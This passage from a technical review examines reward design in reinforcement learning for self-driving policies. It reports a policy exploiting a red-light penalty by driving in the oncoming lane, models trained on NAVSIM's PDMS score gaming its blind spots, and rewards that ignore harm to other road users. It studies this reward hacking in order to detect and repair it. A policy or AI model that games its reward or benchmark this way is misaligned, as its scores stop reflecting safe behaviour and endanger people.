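In early experiments, cars took sharp curves at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, because the simulator put no limit on tyre grip. The comfort term in the published reward would have done little to stop this. It subtracts at most 0.01 points per time step, however hard the car corners, so a second of violent cornering loses less than half the reward for reaching a waypoint. The team gave each vehicle a friction limit that the policy can't observe, and a car that enters a curve too fast now runs wide. With a friction coefficient of 1, for example, a car can take a curve of 20 metres' radius at up to about 50 km/h.

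The team then tested the finished policies in CARLA. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiply the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Running two red lights and one stop sign therefore cuts a perfect score of 100 to 39. On the standard test routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance on average but scored 29. Per kilometre, it hit other vehicles 0.02 times but ran 2.20 red lights and 0.73 stop signs.

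### Going round the red light

The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line on the road where cars have to stop. At full weight, the penalty for driving over a red line is 1 point, equal to the reward for four waypoints. Lights stay red for at most ten seconds and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so waiting sets a car back by about two waypoints at most. A car therefore earns more reward by waiting than by crossing the line.

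But the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to pull into the oncoming lane, pass beside the red line and drive through the junction, which avoids both the penalty and the wait. The reward included a penalty for facing the wrong way along a lane, but it was evidently too weak to prevent this.

The team watched recordings of 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 16% were this exploit. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training code counts that as legal because it penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The team attributes most of the violations to this difference.

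One proposal is an extra penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, but its proposers have not reported testing it. The penalty would have to exempt cars that entered legally, or it would punish them for clearing the junction after the light changes.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in the Gigaflow simulator with a very similar red-light penalty, and it ran only 0.01 red lights per kilometre on the same CARLA routes. The Tartu policy's much higher rate is hard to explain. If 16% of its violations on those routes were exploits, the exploits alone come to about 0.35 per kilometre. The mismatch in definitions doesn't obviously account for the rest, since Gigaflow's published penalty also concerns crossing a stop line on red, and CARLA scored both policies by its own rule.

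Relative to the reward for a waypoint, the maximum Tartu penalty was four times as large as Gigaflow's, so it was not too small by comparison. However, Gigaflow trained on altered copies of CARLA's maps, with a network ten times the size and far more experience. Its stop lines may also have had a different shape. Finding out which of these differences mattered would take training runs that change one of them at a time.

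### Stop signs and a missing rule

The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the team treated every such line as a yield line and set no penalty for driving across it. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car needed to interact with.
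- In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

These behaviours can arise without a loophole in the reward. A policy that was never penalised for passing a stop sign has no incentive to stop at an empty junction. The red-light case is different because the designers had included a penalty, which the policy learned to circumvent.

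Pedestrian crossings had no specific rule either, and the policy behaved inconsistently there. In 64 constructed scenes, it stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases and mostly passed behind them in the rest.

Adding a missing rule to the reward can reduce violations but also lower benchmark scores. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a policy that could observe traffic lights but had no penalty for running them, and its violation rate was 3.88%. Adding a penalty reduced the rate to 2.03%, but the policy's scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, fell in all six settings. nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations, so the policy got no credit there for obeying the lights.

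### Telling an exploit from other errors

When a trained car runs a red light, the cause may be poor learning, a test that defines the offence differently from the reward, a rule missing from the reward, or reward hacking. Someone with the training code can start by using the training reward to score both the incident and a lawful drive from the same starting point. If the lawful drive scores higher, the policy has probably learned poorly. If the offence scores at least as high, more training is unlikely to remove it, and the next step is to check how the reward and the test each treat the incident.

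| Cause | What the training reward shows | Example from the Tartu study | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor learning | The lawful drive scores higher | Stopping halfway round a tight turn | More varied training |
| Different definitions | The training code records no offence, but the test does | Crossing the line just before the light turns red | Use one definition |
| Missing rule | No term covers the offence | Driving past a stop sign at an empty junction | Add a term |
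| Reward hacking | A term exists, but the behaviour avoids triggering it | Passing a red light in the oncoming lane | Close the gap and retrain |

The tight turn is a likely but unproven case. The team suspects that such turns differed too much from anything on the Tartu map.

An exploit can also be hard to distinguish from a missing rule, because in hindsight every exploit can be described as a rule that somebody forgot to include. A further experiment that helps is to change whatever triggers the penalty and see whether the behaviour changes. If a car uses the oncoming lane to avoid crossing the stop line at a red light, it should stay in its own lane when the same light is green.

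The Tartu team ran a test of this kind on stop lines, using 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters despite having priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, only one encounter turned out differently, so the policy was ignoring the lines rather than evading them.

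Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is harder to apply here. It requires a base policy, and pure self-play starts without one. It also requires a true reward, which exists for the merge only because researchers specified one. Because the definition compares total rewards, a policy could drive around red lights without counting as reward hacking if it drove better than its base policy in most other respects.

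## What happens when a benchmark score is used as the reward

The Tartu team wrote its own reward, but developers who refine large driving models by RL often use a benchmark's scoring formula and then report their results on the same benchmark. A common choice is PDMS, the main score of NAVSIM. NAVSIM's designers meant PDMS for comparing finished models, and a high score is weaker evidence of good driving when the model was trained to maximize it.

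### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM takes its scenes from about 120 hours of recorded city driving. Its developers removed scenes that a car could get through by holding its speed and heading, and scenes where the human driver's path scored poorly. In the remaining scenes, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), a car that holds its speed and heading scores 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the human drivers score 0.95.

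For each scene, the model receives sensor data and the car's recent motion, and produces a single four-second plan. A simulated controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan and moves a simplified car accordingly, ten times a second. The traffic is non-reactive. The score depends on the path that the simulated car drove, which can differ from the plan:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

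- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance gained along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
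- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever too close to a collision, assuming that it holds its speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 0 if acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds a limit, and otherwise 1.

A plan that passes every check and covers 80% of the safe distance scores $(5 \times 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917$. If the car clipped a bollard and the other terms stayed the same, the score would halve to 0.458. If it left the road, the score would be 0. NAVSIM calculates the score for each scene and averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting the averages of the five parts into the formula, because this doesn't reproduce the average score.

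As in Knox and colleagues' calculations, the formula implies how much collision risk is acceptable in exchange for more progress. Raising progress from 0.8 to 1 would lift the example plan's score to 1. The expected score would still be higher than before if this change added less than a 1 in 12 chance of an at-fault collision. That is a very high risk for four seconds of driving, although the TTC term reduces the gain if the car also has near misses.

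### From test score to training signal

PDMS is convenient as a reward. Yang and colleagues note that scores of this kind take little compute and are easy to reproduce. Because the model plans only once per scene, training doesn't require generating new camera images. Using the score as a reward also distinguishes good plans from bad ones that are equally far from the human path, which imitation doesn't do.

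Using a benchmark score as the reward does raise the score. In *DriveFine* (2026), Dang, Ang and colleagues used RL to raise a model's PDMS from 0.867 to 0.896. The best planners now score as well as the human drivers. In *CLOVER* (2026), Ang, Yang and colleagues reached 0.945 with a planner that learned from the same scoring rules, though they don't class their method as RL.

Many of these projects use GRPO, which for NAVSIM compares several plans for the same scene rather than several whole drives. If plan $i$ out of $K$ has score $R_i$, its *advantage* is

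$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Suppose a model samples four plans. One is perfect and scores 1, one is the 0.917 plan from above, one makes full progress but fails the TTC check and scores 0.583, and one leaves the road and scores 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.39, so the advantages are 0.95, 0.74, −0.11 and −1.59. The network then changes to reduce the loss

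$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta D$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the plan's probability under the updated network divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping limits how much one large change in a plan's probability can improve the loss. $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the imitation-trained model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that distance. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.002$. Dang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation.

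The score is the only information about driving quality in this update. Two plans with the same score get the same advantage, even if one keeps to its lane and the other drives towards oncoming traffic.

### Three blind spots

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu et al., 2026) tested whether gains in PDMS still meant better driving after models had trained on it. The study measured many aspects of driving separately in released models from before and after RL. A difference between two plans can disappear from the score because the formula leaves it out, a threshold hides it, or the simulated controller smooths it away.

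NAVSIM's software calculates whether a car is driving against the traffic, but PDMS gives this measurement no weight. Zhu and colleagues built 42 matched pairs of paths to test the effect. One path in each pair followed the route, and the other ran to one side of it at the same speed, in the wrong direction for that lane. The wrong-way paths went 8.80 metres against the traffic on average, yet the mean difference in score between the paths in a pair was 0.000019. The wrong-way paths would have scored 0.80 lower if direction were a multiplier, as collisions are, but only 0.28 lower if it had a weight of 5, the same as progress. PDMS has no term for red lights either, so the Tartu policy could have driven around them through the oncoming lane without losing any points, provided it hit no one.

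Pass-or-fail terms create the second blind spot. Plans failed the comfort term in only 0.14% of the 291,504 evaluations that Zhu and colleagues ran, so in practice it barely distinguishes between plans. They also examined 800 candidate plans per scene from the RL-trained model DiffusionDriveV2. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans tied for the top score, about 147 of them on average. Zhu and colleagues compared the tied plans by *heading jitter*, which adds up how much the rate of turning changes along a plan, so it is close to zero for a steady curve and high for a wobbling path. It ranged from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians among the tied plans.

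The same thing happened with another model, Plan-R1, on the nuPlan benchmark. RL raised its closed-loop score in non-reactive traffic from 0.855 to 0.889. Its average peak jerk in the direction of travel rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, but the comfort term fell only from 0.999 to 0.997.

The third blind spot is the controller, which smooths a jerky plan before NAVSIM scores it. After RL, the average peak acceleration in the plans of ReCogDrive-2B, the smaller version of a driving model, rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The peak in the simulated car's motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the positions in DiffusionDriveV2's plans, which removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

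A blind spot allows behaviour to get worse but does not force it to, as a comparison of ReCogDrive-2B with another model, NoRD, shows:

| Average over NAVSIM's test scenes | ReCogDrive-2B before RL | ReCogDrive-2B after RL | NoRD before RL | NoRD after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Direction compliance (higher is better) | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping (higher is better) | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
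| Heading jitter, radians (lower is better) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B's direction compliance fell slightly, which increased its shortfall from a perfect 1 by about two-thirds. NoRD improved on all four measures, but it started from a much lower score and so had more obvious faults to fix. Even after RL, its PDMS was lower than ReCogDrive-2B's had been before RL.

The effect can occur without training. TOAD searches for higher-scoring plans without changing the network. After one round of search, the actual PDMS of the plan with the highest predicted score had risen by 0.008, but direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91.

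### Gains that reverse when the car replans

A self-driving car on the road follows only the beginning of each plan before it makes a new one. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested the models in closed loop, in 288 scenes where a different planner had failed. Each model replanned every half second for four seconds, using newly rendered camera images.

Every scene was run in two ways. In one, NAVSIM's controller followed each plan. In the other, called *playback*, the simulator placed the car exactly at the plan's position for half a second later, at the speed the plan implied. The scenes, non-reactive traffic, scoring and each model's first plan were the same in both.

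| Model | Closed-loop PDMS with controller, before → after RL | Closed-loop PDMS with playback, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

RL raised ReCogDrive-2B's score by 0.218 with the controller but lowered it by 0.236 with playback. After RL, Qwen-Drive's road departures fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD improved with both the controller and playback.

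Qwen-Drive went wrong when it replaced one plan with the next. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans after RL had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the model replanned after half a second, before the car reached that part of the plan, and the new plan's speed was on average 2.2 m/s higher than the old plan's for the same moment. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road, while the imitation-trained version stayed on it.

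NAVSIM's ordinary test can't reveal this, because the car follows its first plan to the end. When Zhu and colleagues held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed, switching from the controller to playback changed the RL model's score by only 0.005. The problem appears to build up as the car replans. Having the controller follow the plans reduced the average upward revision in speed to 0.58 m/s, from 2.17 m/s in the matching playback runs.

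Real cars have controllers too, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller working well together is not a failure of the benchmark, but they worry about how far the improvement extends. The reward scored plans only after a particular simulated controller had followed them, and the three reversals show that the gains may disappear when that controller is changed or removed. The three models ended up better than the imitation policies they started from when tested with the controller, but worse under playback. Whether this is reward hacking depends on which simulation better represents the road, because ending up worse than the starting policy is central to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

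The experiment doesn't establish why the gains reversed. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the models learned to exploit the smoothing, and Qwen-Drive's simulated car followed its plans more closely after RL. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which might have protected it, but testing that would mean training the same model with and without the restriction. The matched comparison covers only short, difficult scenes with non-reactive traffic. In earlier playback runs with reactive traffic, both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive also got worse after RL. None of these results show how the models would drive on a real road.

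### A wider score

An obvious repair is to add the missing terms. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, did this in the second version of NAVSIM, which uses the Extended PDM Score:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

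DDC is driving-direction compliance and TLC is traffic-light compliance. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the lane-keeping term, LK, as a penalty for staying too far from the lane centre for too long, except at junctions. HC checks comfort over the recorded past and simulated future together. EC, or extended comfort, compares plans made at successive moments and fails if they lead to noticeably different motion.

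The direction multiplier closes the gap in the wrong-way test, but the new formula doesn't penalise the model for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. Cao and colleagues included this exemption for cases such as crossing into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. A model could therefore drive the wrong way in such a scene for no good reason without being penalised.

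The full test has a second stage. Cao and colleagues rendered camera images from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The model has to plan again from these positions, and the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, so a model that plans well only from situations a human driver reached can't score well.

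Zhu and colleagues ran this test on the same RL-trained models. ReCogDrive-2B went from 0.278 before RL to 0.270 after, ReCogDrive-8B from 0.263 to 0.255 and Qwen-Drive from 0.303 to 0.306, all changes too small to distinguish from zero. NoRD rose from 0.178 to 0.257. In the first stage, ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort (EC) fell from 0.76 to 0.33, so its successive plans disagreed much more often. But EC has only 2 of the 16 points of weight in the average, so failing it lowers a plan's EPDMS by at most 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1.

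The wider formula probably isn't the only reason the gains disappeared. When Zhu and colleagues applied EPDMS to the plans the models had already made in the same 450 scenes, all three models kept gains of 0.06 to 0.08. The gains disappeared in the full test, which made the models plan again from rendered images, even in the original scenes.

Dang and colleagues had reported a stronger effect, in which training on PDMS significantly lowered EPDMS for diffusion planners, which build a path by gradually removing random noise. They call this reward hacking. ReCogDrive was one of their examples, but Zhu and colleagues found that both versions gained when they rescored existing plans. The rescoring left out the comparison between successive plans, where ReCogDrive did worst, and for some of their comparisons Dang and colleagues used an early version of the scoring code that had a bug. Either could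 explain the disagreement. Dang and colleagues' own planner, which builds its path from discrete tokens, gained on both scores when trained on PDMS.

### Closing known loopholes in advance

Lu and colleagues, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and two universities, looked for exploits in a Waymo benchmark before training. People had rated up to three possible paths for each scene. A model's plan scores well if it is close to a highly rated path at two checkpoints, three and five seconds ahead.

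They found two loopholes. A plan could wander between the checkpoints as long as it was in the right place at both. The benchmark also used whichever rated path gave the highest score, so a model could learn to aim for the easiest one. For training, Lu and colleagues put a checkpoint at every second from one to five. They also replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

$$\tilde{R}_a = \sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\; y_p\, d_{p,a}$$

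Here $y_p$ is the human rating of path $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ shrinks as the plan gets further from that path at checkpoint $a$. A larger $\tau$ gives the best-rated paths more of the weight. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the model can't change them by moving its plan towards an easier path.

The model's score on the unchanged benchmark rose from about 7.7 to 8.2 in scenes that Lu and colleagues had kept out of RL training. Their method also made the model sample plans for eight intentions, such as turning or changing lanes, so the gain doesn't show how much the two repairs contributed.

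Closing loopholes also doesn't stop a model from overfitting to its training scenes. Lu and colleagues' model gained about 1.3 points on the full set of scenes, most of which they had used for RL, but only 0.5 on the held-out scenes. Curious-VLA, another model in the comparison, gained 1.3 points on the full set and 0.15 on the held-out scenes.

Pass-or-fail safety limits cause a related problem. In *FlowR2A* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained a model without RL to produce plans for a requested score. They found that high-scoring plans often lie right at the edge of a safety limit. With pass-or-fail labels, asking for higher scores made the model more aggressive, and its overall performance fell. They replaced two of the labels with values for every time step, showing when a plan came close to a collision or left the road. They also added a little noise to the progress and total scores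 so that the model relied on them less.

### Staying close to human driving

Besides the penalty $\beta D$ in GRPO, some methods include similarity to human driving in the reward itself. Yang and colleagues describe DriveDPO, which ranks plans by a combination of similarity to the human path and rule-based safety.

Zhu and colleagues' results show that encouraging a model to drive like a human is not always enough. Qwen-Drive's reward already encouraged it to stay close to the recorded human path, but its gain still reversed, by more than that of any other model they tested. One plausible reason is that this part of the reward applied only to single plans made from recorded moments, not to the situations the car reached after several rounds of replanning, where Qwen-Drive failed. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does cover the situations a policy reaches, but using it here would require closed-loop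 drives during training, and the single-plan reward is attractive largely because it avoids them.

TOAD gives some evidence that it helps to limit the search for high scores. Its search penalises discomfort and moving too far from the network's original plan. After ten rounds, the plans it selected had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the plans with the highest predicted scores. Ang and colleagues take a similar approach when testing on EPDMS. Among plans with nearly equal scores, their planner favours those close to the output of a plain imitation model, which reduces jitter between successive plans.

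### Measuring behaviour beside the score

Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing continuous measurements, such as peak jerk and heading jitter, next to the score, for both the plan and the motion the controller produced. Measuring the plan as well is important. When they replaced the comfort check with three continuous versions, DiffusionDriveV2 kept 65–98% of its lead over its imitation-trained predecessor, partly because every version still measured the smoothed motion rather than the plan.

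Separate figures can also show why a gain is misleading. NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091 after RL, even though its plans became slower and shorter. The gain came from safer plans, because PDMS sets progress to zero whenever a plan collides with a road user or leaves the road. The share of plans that did neither rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress among those plans hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.847.

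Such measurements help people judge a trained model, but they do not affect training unless somebody acts on them. If developers add them to the reward, the model will train on them too, and the whole score will need testing again.

### Do open-loop gains predict closed-loop driving?

NAVSIM's scores are a reasonable guide to how different models compare in closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners on the nuPlan simulator, using a reduced EPDMS. Differences in the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and differences in a single-stage version accounted for about 70%. The older measure, distance from the human path, had almost no relationship with closed-loop driving.

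Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight models on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. The rankings by PDMS and by Bench2Drive's driving score had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83, and the collision term was much weaker, at 0.45. All eight models scored between 0.978 and 0.995 on the collision term, which leaves little to rank them by, so its lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

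Of the eight models, SafeDrive had the best collision, road and TTC scores. It ranked third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which they say Bench2Drive penalizes. Their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the models that overtook it, and the version of Bench2Drive in their comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score. The drop may be due to chance, since there are only eight models and scores vary by about five points out of 100 between runs.

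A correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores across models doesn't show what happens when one model trains on the open-loop score. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could improve an open-loop score without improving closed-loop driving. Zhu and colleagues' data allow a rough check for five methods: the four RL-trained models and TOAD's search. On the difficult scenes, open-loop PDMS rose for all four RL models and fell slightly for TOAD. With the controller, closed-loop scores rose for all five methods, so the open-loop and closed-loop changes had the same direction for the four RL models. With playback, they had the same direction only for NoRD.

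## Harm to other road users that the reward leaves out

The Tartu policy that drove around red lights had to evade a penalty, but a policy faces no penalty for a kind of harm that its reward leaves out. Knox and colleagues point out that omitted outcomes don't change the reward, and the outcomes that matter in driving include effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and the climate. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car still drives fast through puddles to save time, and soaks people on the pavement.

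Single-agent training, as Rahmani and colleagues describe it, treats other road users as part of the environment. Delaying or frightening them does not lower the car's reward unless a reward term measures it.

### A lane change that saves two seconds

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a lorry at 15 m/s, and a car is approaching in the next lane at 25 m/s. By pulling out 12.5 metres in front of that car, the ego vehicle would save two seconds. The other driver would have to slow to 15 m/s. If $v_f$ is the follower's speed, $v_e$ the ego vehicle's speed and $g$ the gap, the gentlest braking that avoids a collision is

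$$\frac{(v_f - v_e)^2}{2g} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 12.5} = 4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is hard braking, and it allows no time to react. If the follower then speeds up again at 1 m/s², it takes 12.5 seconds to cover a distance it would otherwise have covered in 10. It loses 2.5 seconds, more than the ego vehicle gains.

A standard reward might add one point for each second saved and subtract a large penalty for a collision. The alternative below also subtracts 0.3 points for each m/s the vehicle behind has to slow down.

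| | Stay behind the lorry | Pull out now | Wait for a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the ego vehicle saves | 0 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Speed the follower loses | 0 m/s | 10 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Standard reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward with the braking term | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |

The standard reward favours pulling out at once, and the braking term makes it better to wait. If the braking term's weight were below 0.125 points per m/s, the policy would still cut in, and if it were above 0.5, the policy would stay behind the lorry.

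### Why training can hide the harm

With non-reactive traffic, the follower in this example keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle 1.25 seconds later. Whether the policy loses any reward depends on how the code assigns fault.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, publish rules modelled on those of the nuPlan benchmark. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into something ahead of it or comes into contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. If another car hits it from behind or from the side, it is at fault only while changing lanes, which the code defines as overlapping two lanes while drifting sideways. The ego vehicle would therefore be at fault if it were hit halfway through a lane change, but it appears not to be at fault under these rules once it has settled into its new lane.

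Other researchers excuse different collisions. *TreeIRL* (2025) counts only collisions the ego vehicle could have avoided by slowing down, which are roughly the frontal ones. In its nuPlan training, *CaRL* (2025) ignores any collision that happens while the ego vehicle is stationary, so a car that stopped across a cycle lane would not be penalized if a cyclist rode into it. *NAVSIM*'s developers list its fault rules among the things they want to improve. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tightens those rules in three ways, one of which puts the ego vehicle at fault for side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.

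Such exemptions make sense because replayed cars may hit an ego vehicle that has only slowed down, and counting those collisions would discourage caution. But a rule based on where the cars touched can't always distinguish an ego vehicle that braked for a pedestrian from one that has just cut in.

With reactive traffic, the follower brakes as the simulated cyclist did, and the ego vehicle gets its two points. The reactions may also be crude, since Peng and colleagues found that rule-based cars respond to cut-ins only in limited ways. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's reactive mode applies only to vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths.

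The braking formula above needs only positions and speeds. A developer could therefore use it to penalise a cut-in even when the simulated follower never brakes.

### Other drivers and passengers

A reward can also protect the ego vehicle in ways that disadvantage other drivers. *PredictionNet* (2021) penalised an RL policy whenever it had a collision or a neighbouring car cut in ahead of it. The neighbour managed to cut in 88% of the time against standard adaptive cruise control, 56% against a policy that imitated human drivers, and 2% against the RL policy, which had learned to speed up and close the gap. The researchers wanted to discourage aggressive cut-ins, and the penalty did so, but as published it does not distinguish between an aggressive driver and one whose lane is about to end.

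Leaving comfort out of the reward can also make the ride worse for passengers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with no term for comfort or driving in the right direction. On nuPlan, the policy matched a rule-based planner's score of 99 out of 100 for making progress, but scored 39 for comfort against the planner's 95. On a harder set of 80 hand-designed scenarios, it scored 11 for comfort against the planner's 94, and 61 for driving in the right direction against the planner's 100.

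### Longer journeys for everyone else

Some harm is too spread out to notice at any one junction. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 human drivers who travelled through the small Hungarian town of Csömör every day, each with three routes to choose from. The drivers learned from experience which routes were quickest. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with RL cars, trained the cars while the remaining humans stuck to what they had learned, and finally let both groups adapt to each other. They repeated the experiment with different rewards.

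| What the RL cars' reward measured | Time saved by RL cars | Time saved by human drivers | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | 4.57% | −0.70% | 0.96% |
| Half own, half everyone's | 4.21% | −0.66% | 0.87% |
| Everyone's travel time | −23.06% | 0.27% | −7.06% |
| Delay to human drivers (more is better) | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The selfish cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Average travel time still improved, so a score based on that average would not have shown that human drivers' trips took longer. The increase was small, and the researchers ran each experiment only three times. But it was about the same for all four rewards that included the car's own travel time, two of which are not in the table.

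Giving everyone's travel time half the weight in the reward made almost no difference to human drivers. Giving it all the weight slowed traffic down, which means the cars failed to learn what they were rewarded for. One likely reason is that each car learned separately, from an average over everyone who set off within five minutes of it. About 200 drivers set off in a typical ten minutes, so one car's choice of route would barely change its reward.

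*RouteRL* (2025) reports that RL cars can also lengthen human drivers' journeys on a simulated network in Cologne. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, argue that simulation can't establish the size of such effects because no accurate model of human route choice exists. Training in a real city could destabilise its traffic as people and cars adapted to each other. RL can also be used to improve traffic, which was the aim of a field test with 100 cars.

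### Driving conventions that people don't share

In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars, so people are missing from the traffic as well as from the reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. This can work well as long as every other car does the same.

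Distelzweig and colleagues measured how well self-play policies cope with other drivers. Their policy caused almost no collisions when driving with copies of itself, but its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high with rule-based cars. That rate did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training, and adding reward terms for comfort and lane position widened the gap. The result shows how closely the policy had adapted to its own copies, although rule-based cars aren't human drivers either.

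Cornelisse and colleagues corrected for this with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first trained a small imitation policy $\tau$ on the recordings. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, while minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

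The first term is the ordinary RL loss. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ for an observation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The average covers observations that the new policy reaches while driving, not just recorded ones.

The team tested the policies among replayed human traffic in 10,000 scenarios not used in training. SMART, in the last column, is a model trained by imitation on the full dataset.

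| | Plain self-play | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | SMART, 52 days of human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Using 30 hours of recordings instead of 30 minutes didn't reduce at-fault collisions any further. The policies trained with human data also took longer to reach the goal, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Discounting encourages hurry, since a discount factor of 0.99 per step would make the goal worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds but only 0.53 after 6.4. In videos, these policies left more space, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. Their crashes were also milder, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23% to 2%.

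The improvement is smaller if every collision counts. The policy's at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, but collisions classed as not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of drives, perhaps because replayed cars ran into a policy that now drove more slowly. The policy also left the road more often. Replayed traffic is a limited test of coordination because the other road users cannot respond to the policy. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against replays had even fewer at-fault collisions in that traffic, 0.2–0.3%. But they did worse than the human-anchored policies when each drove among copies of itself, and none of these policies has driven among real people.

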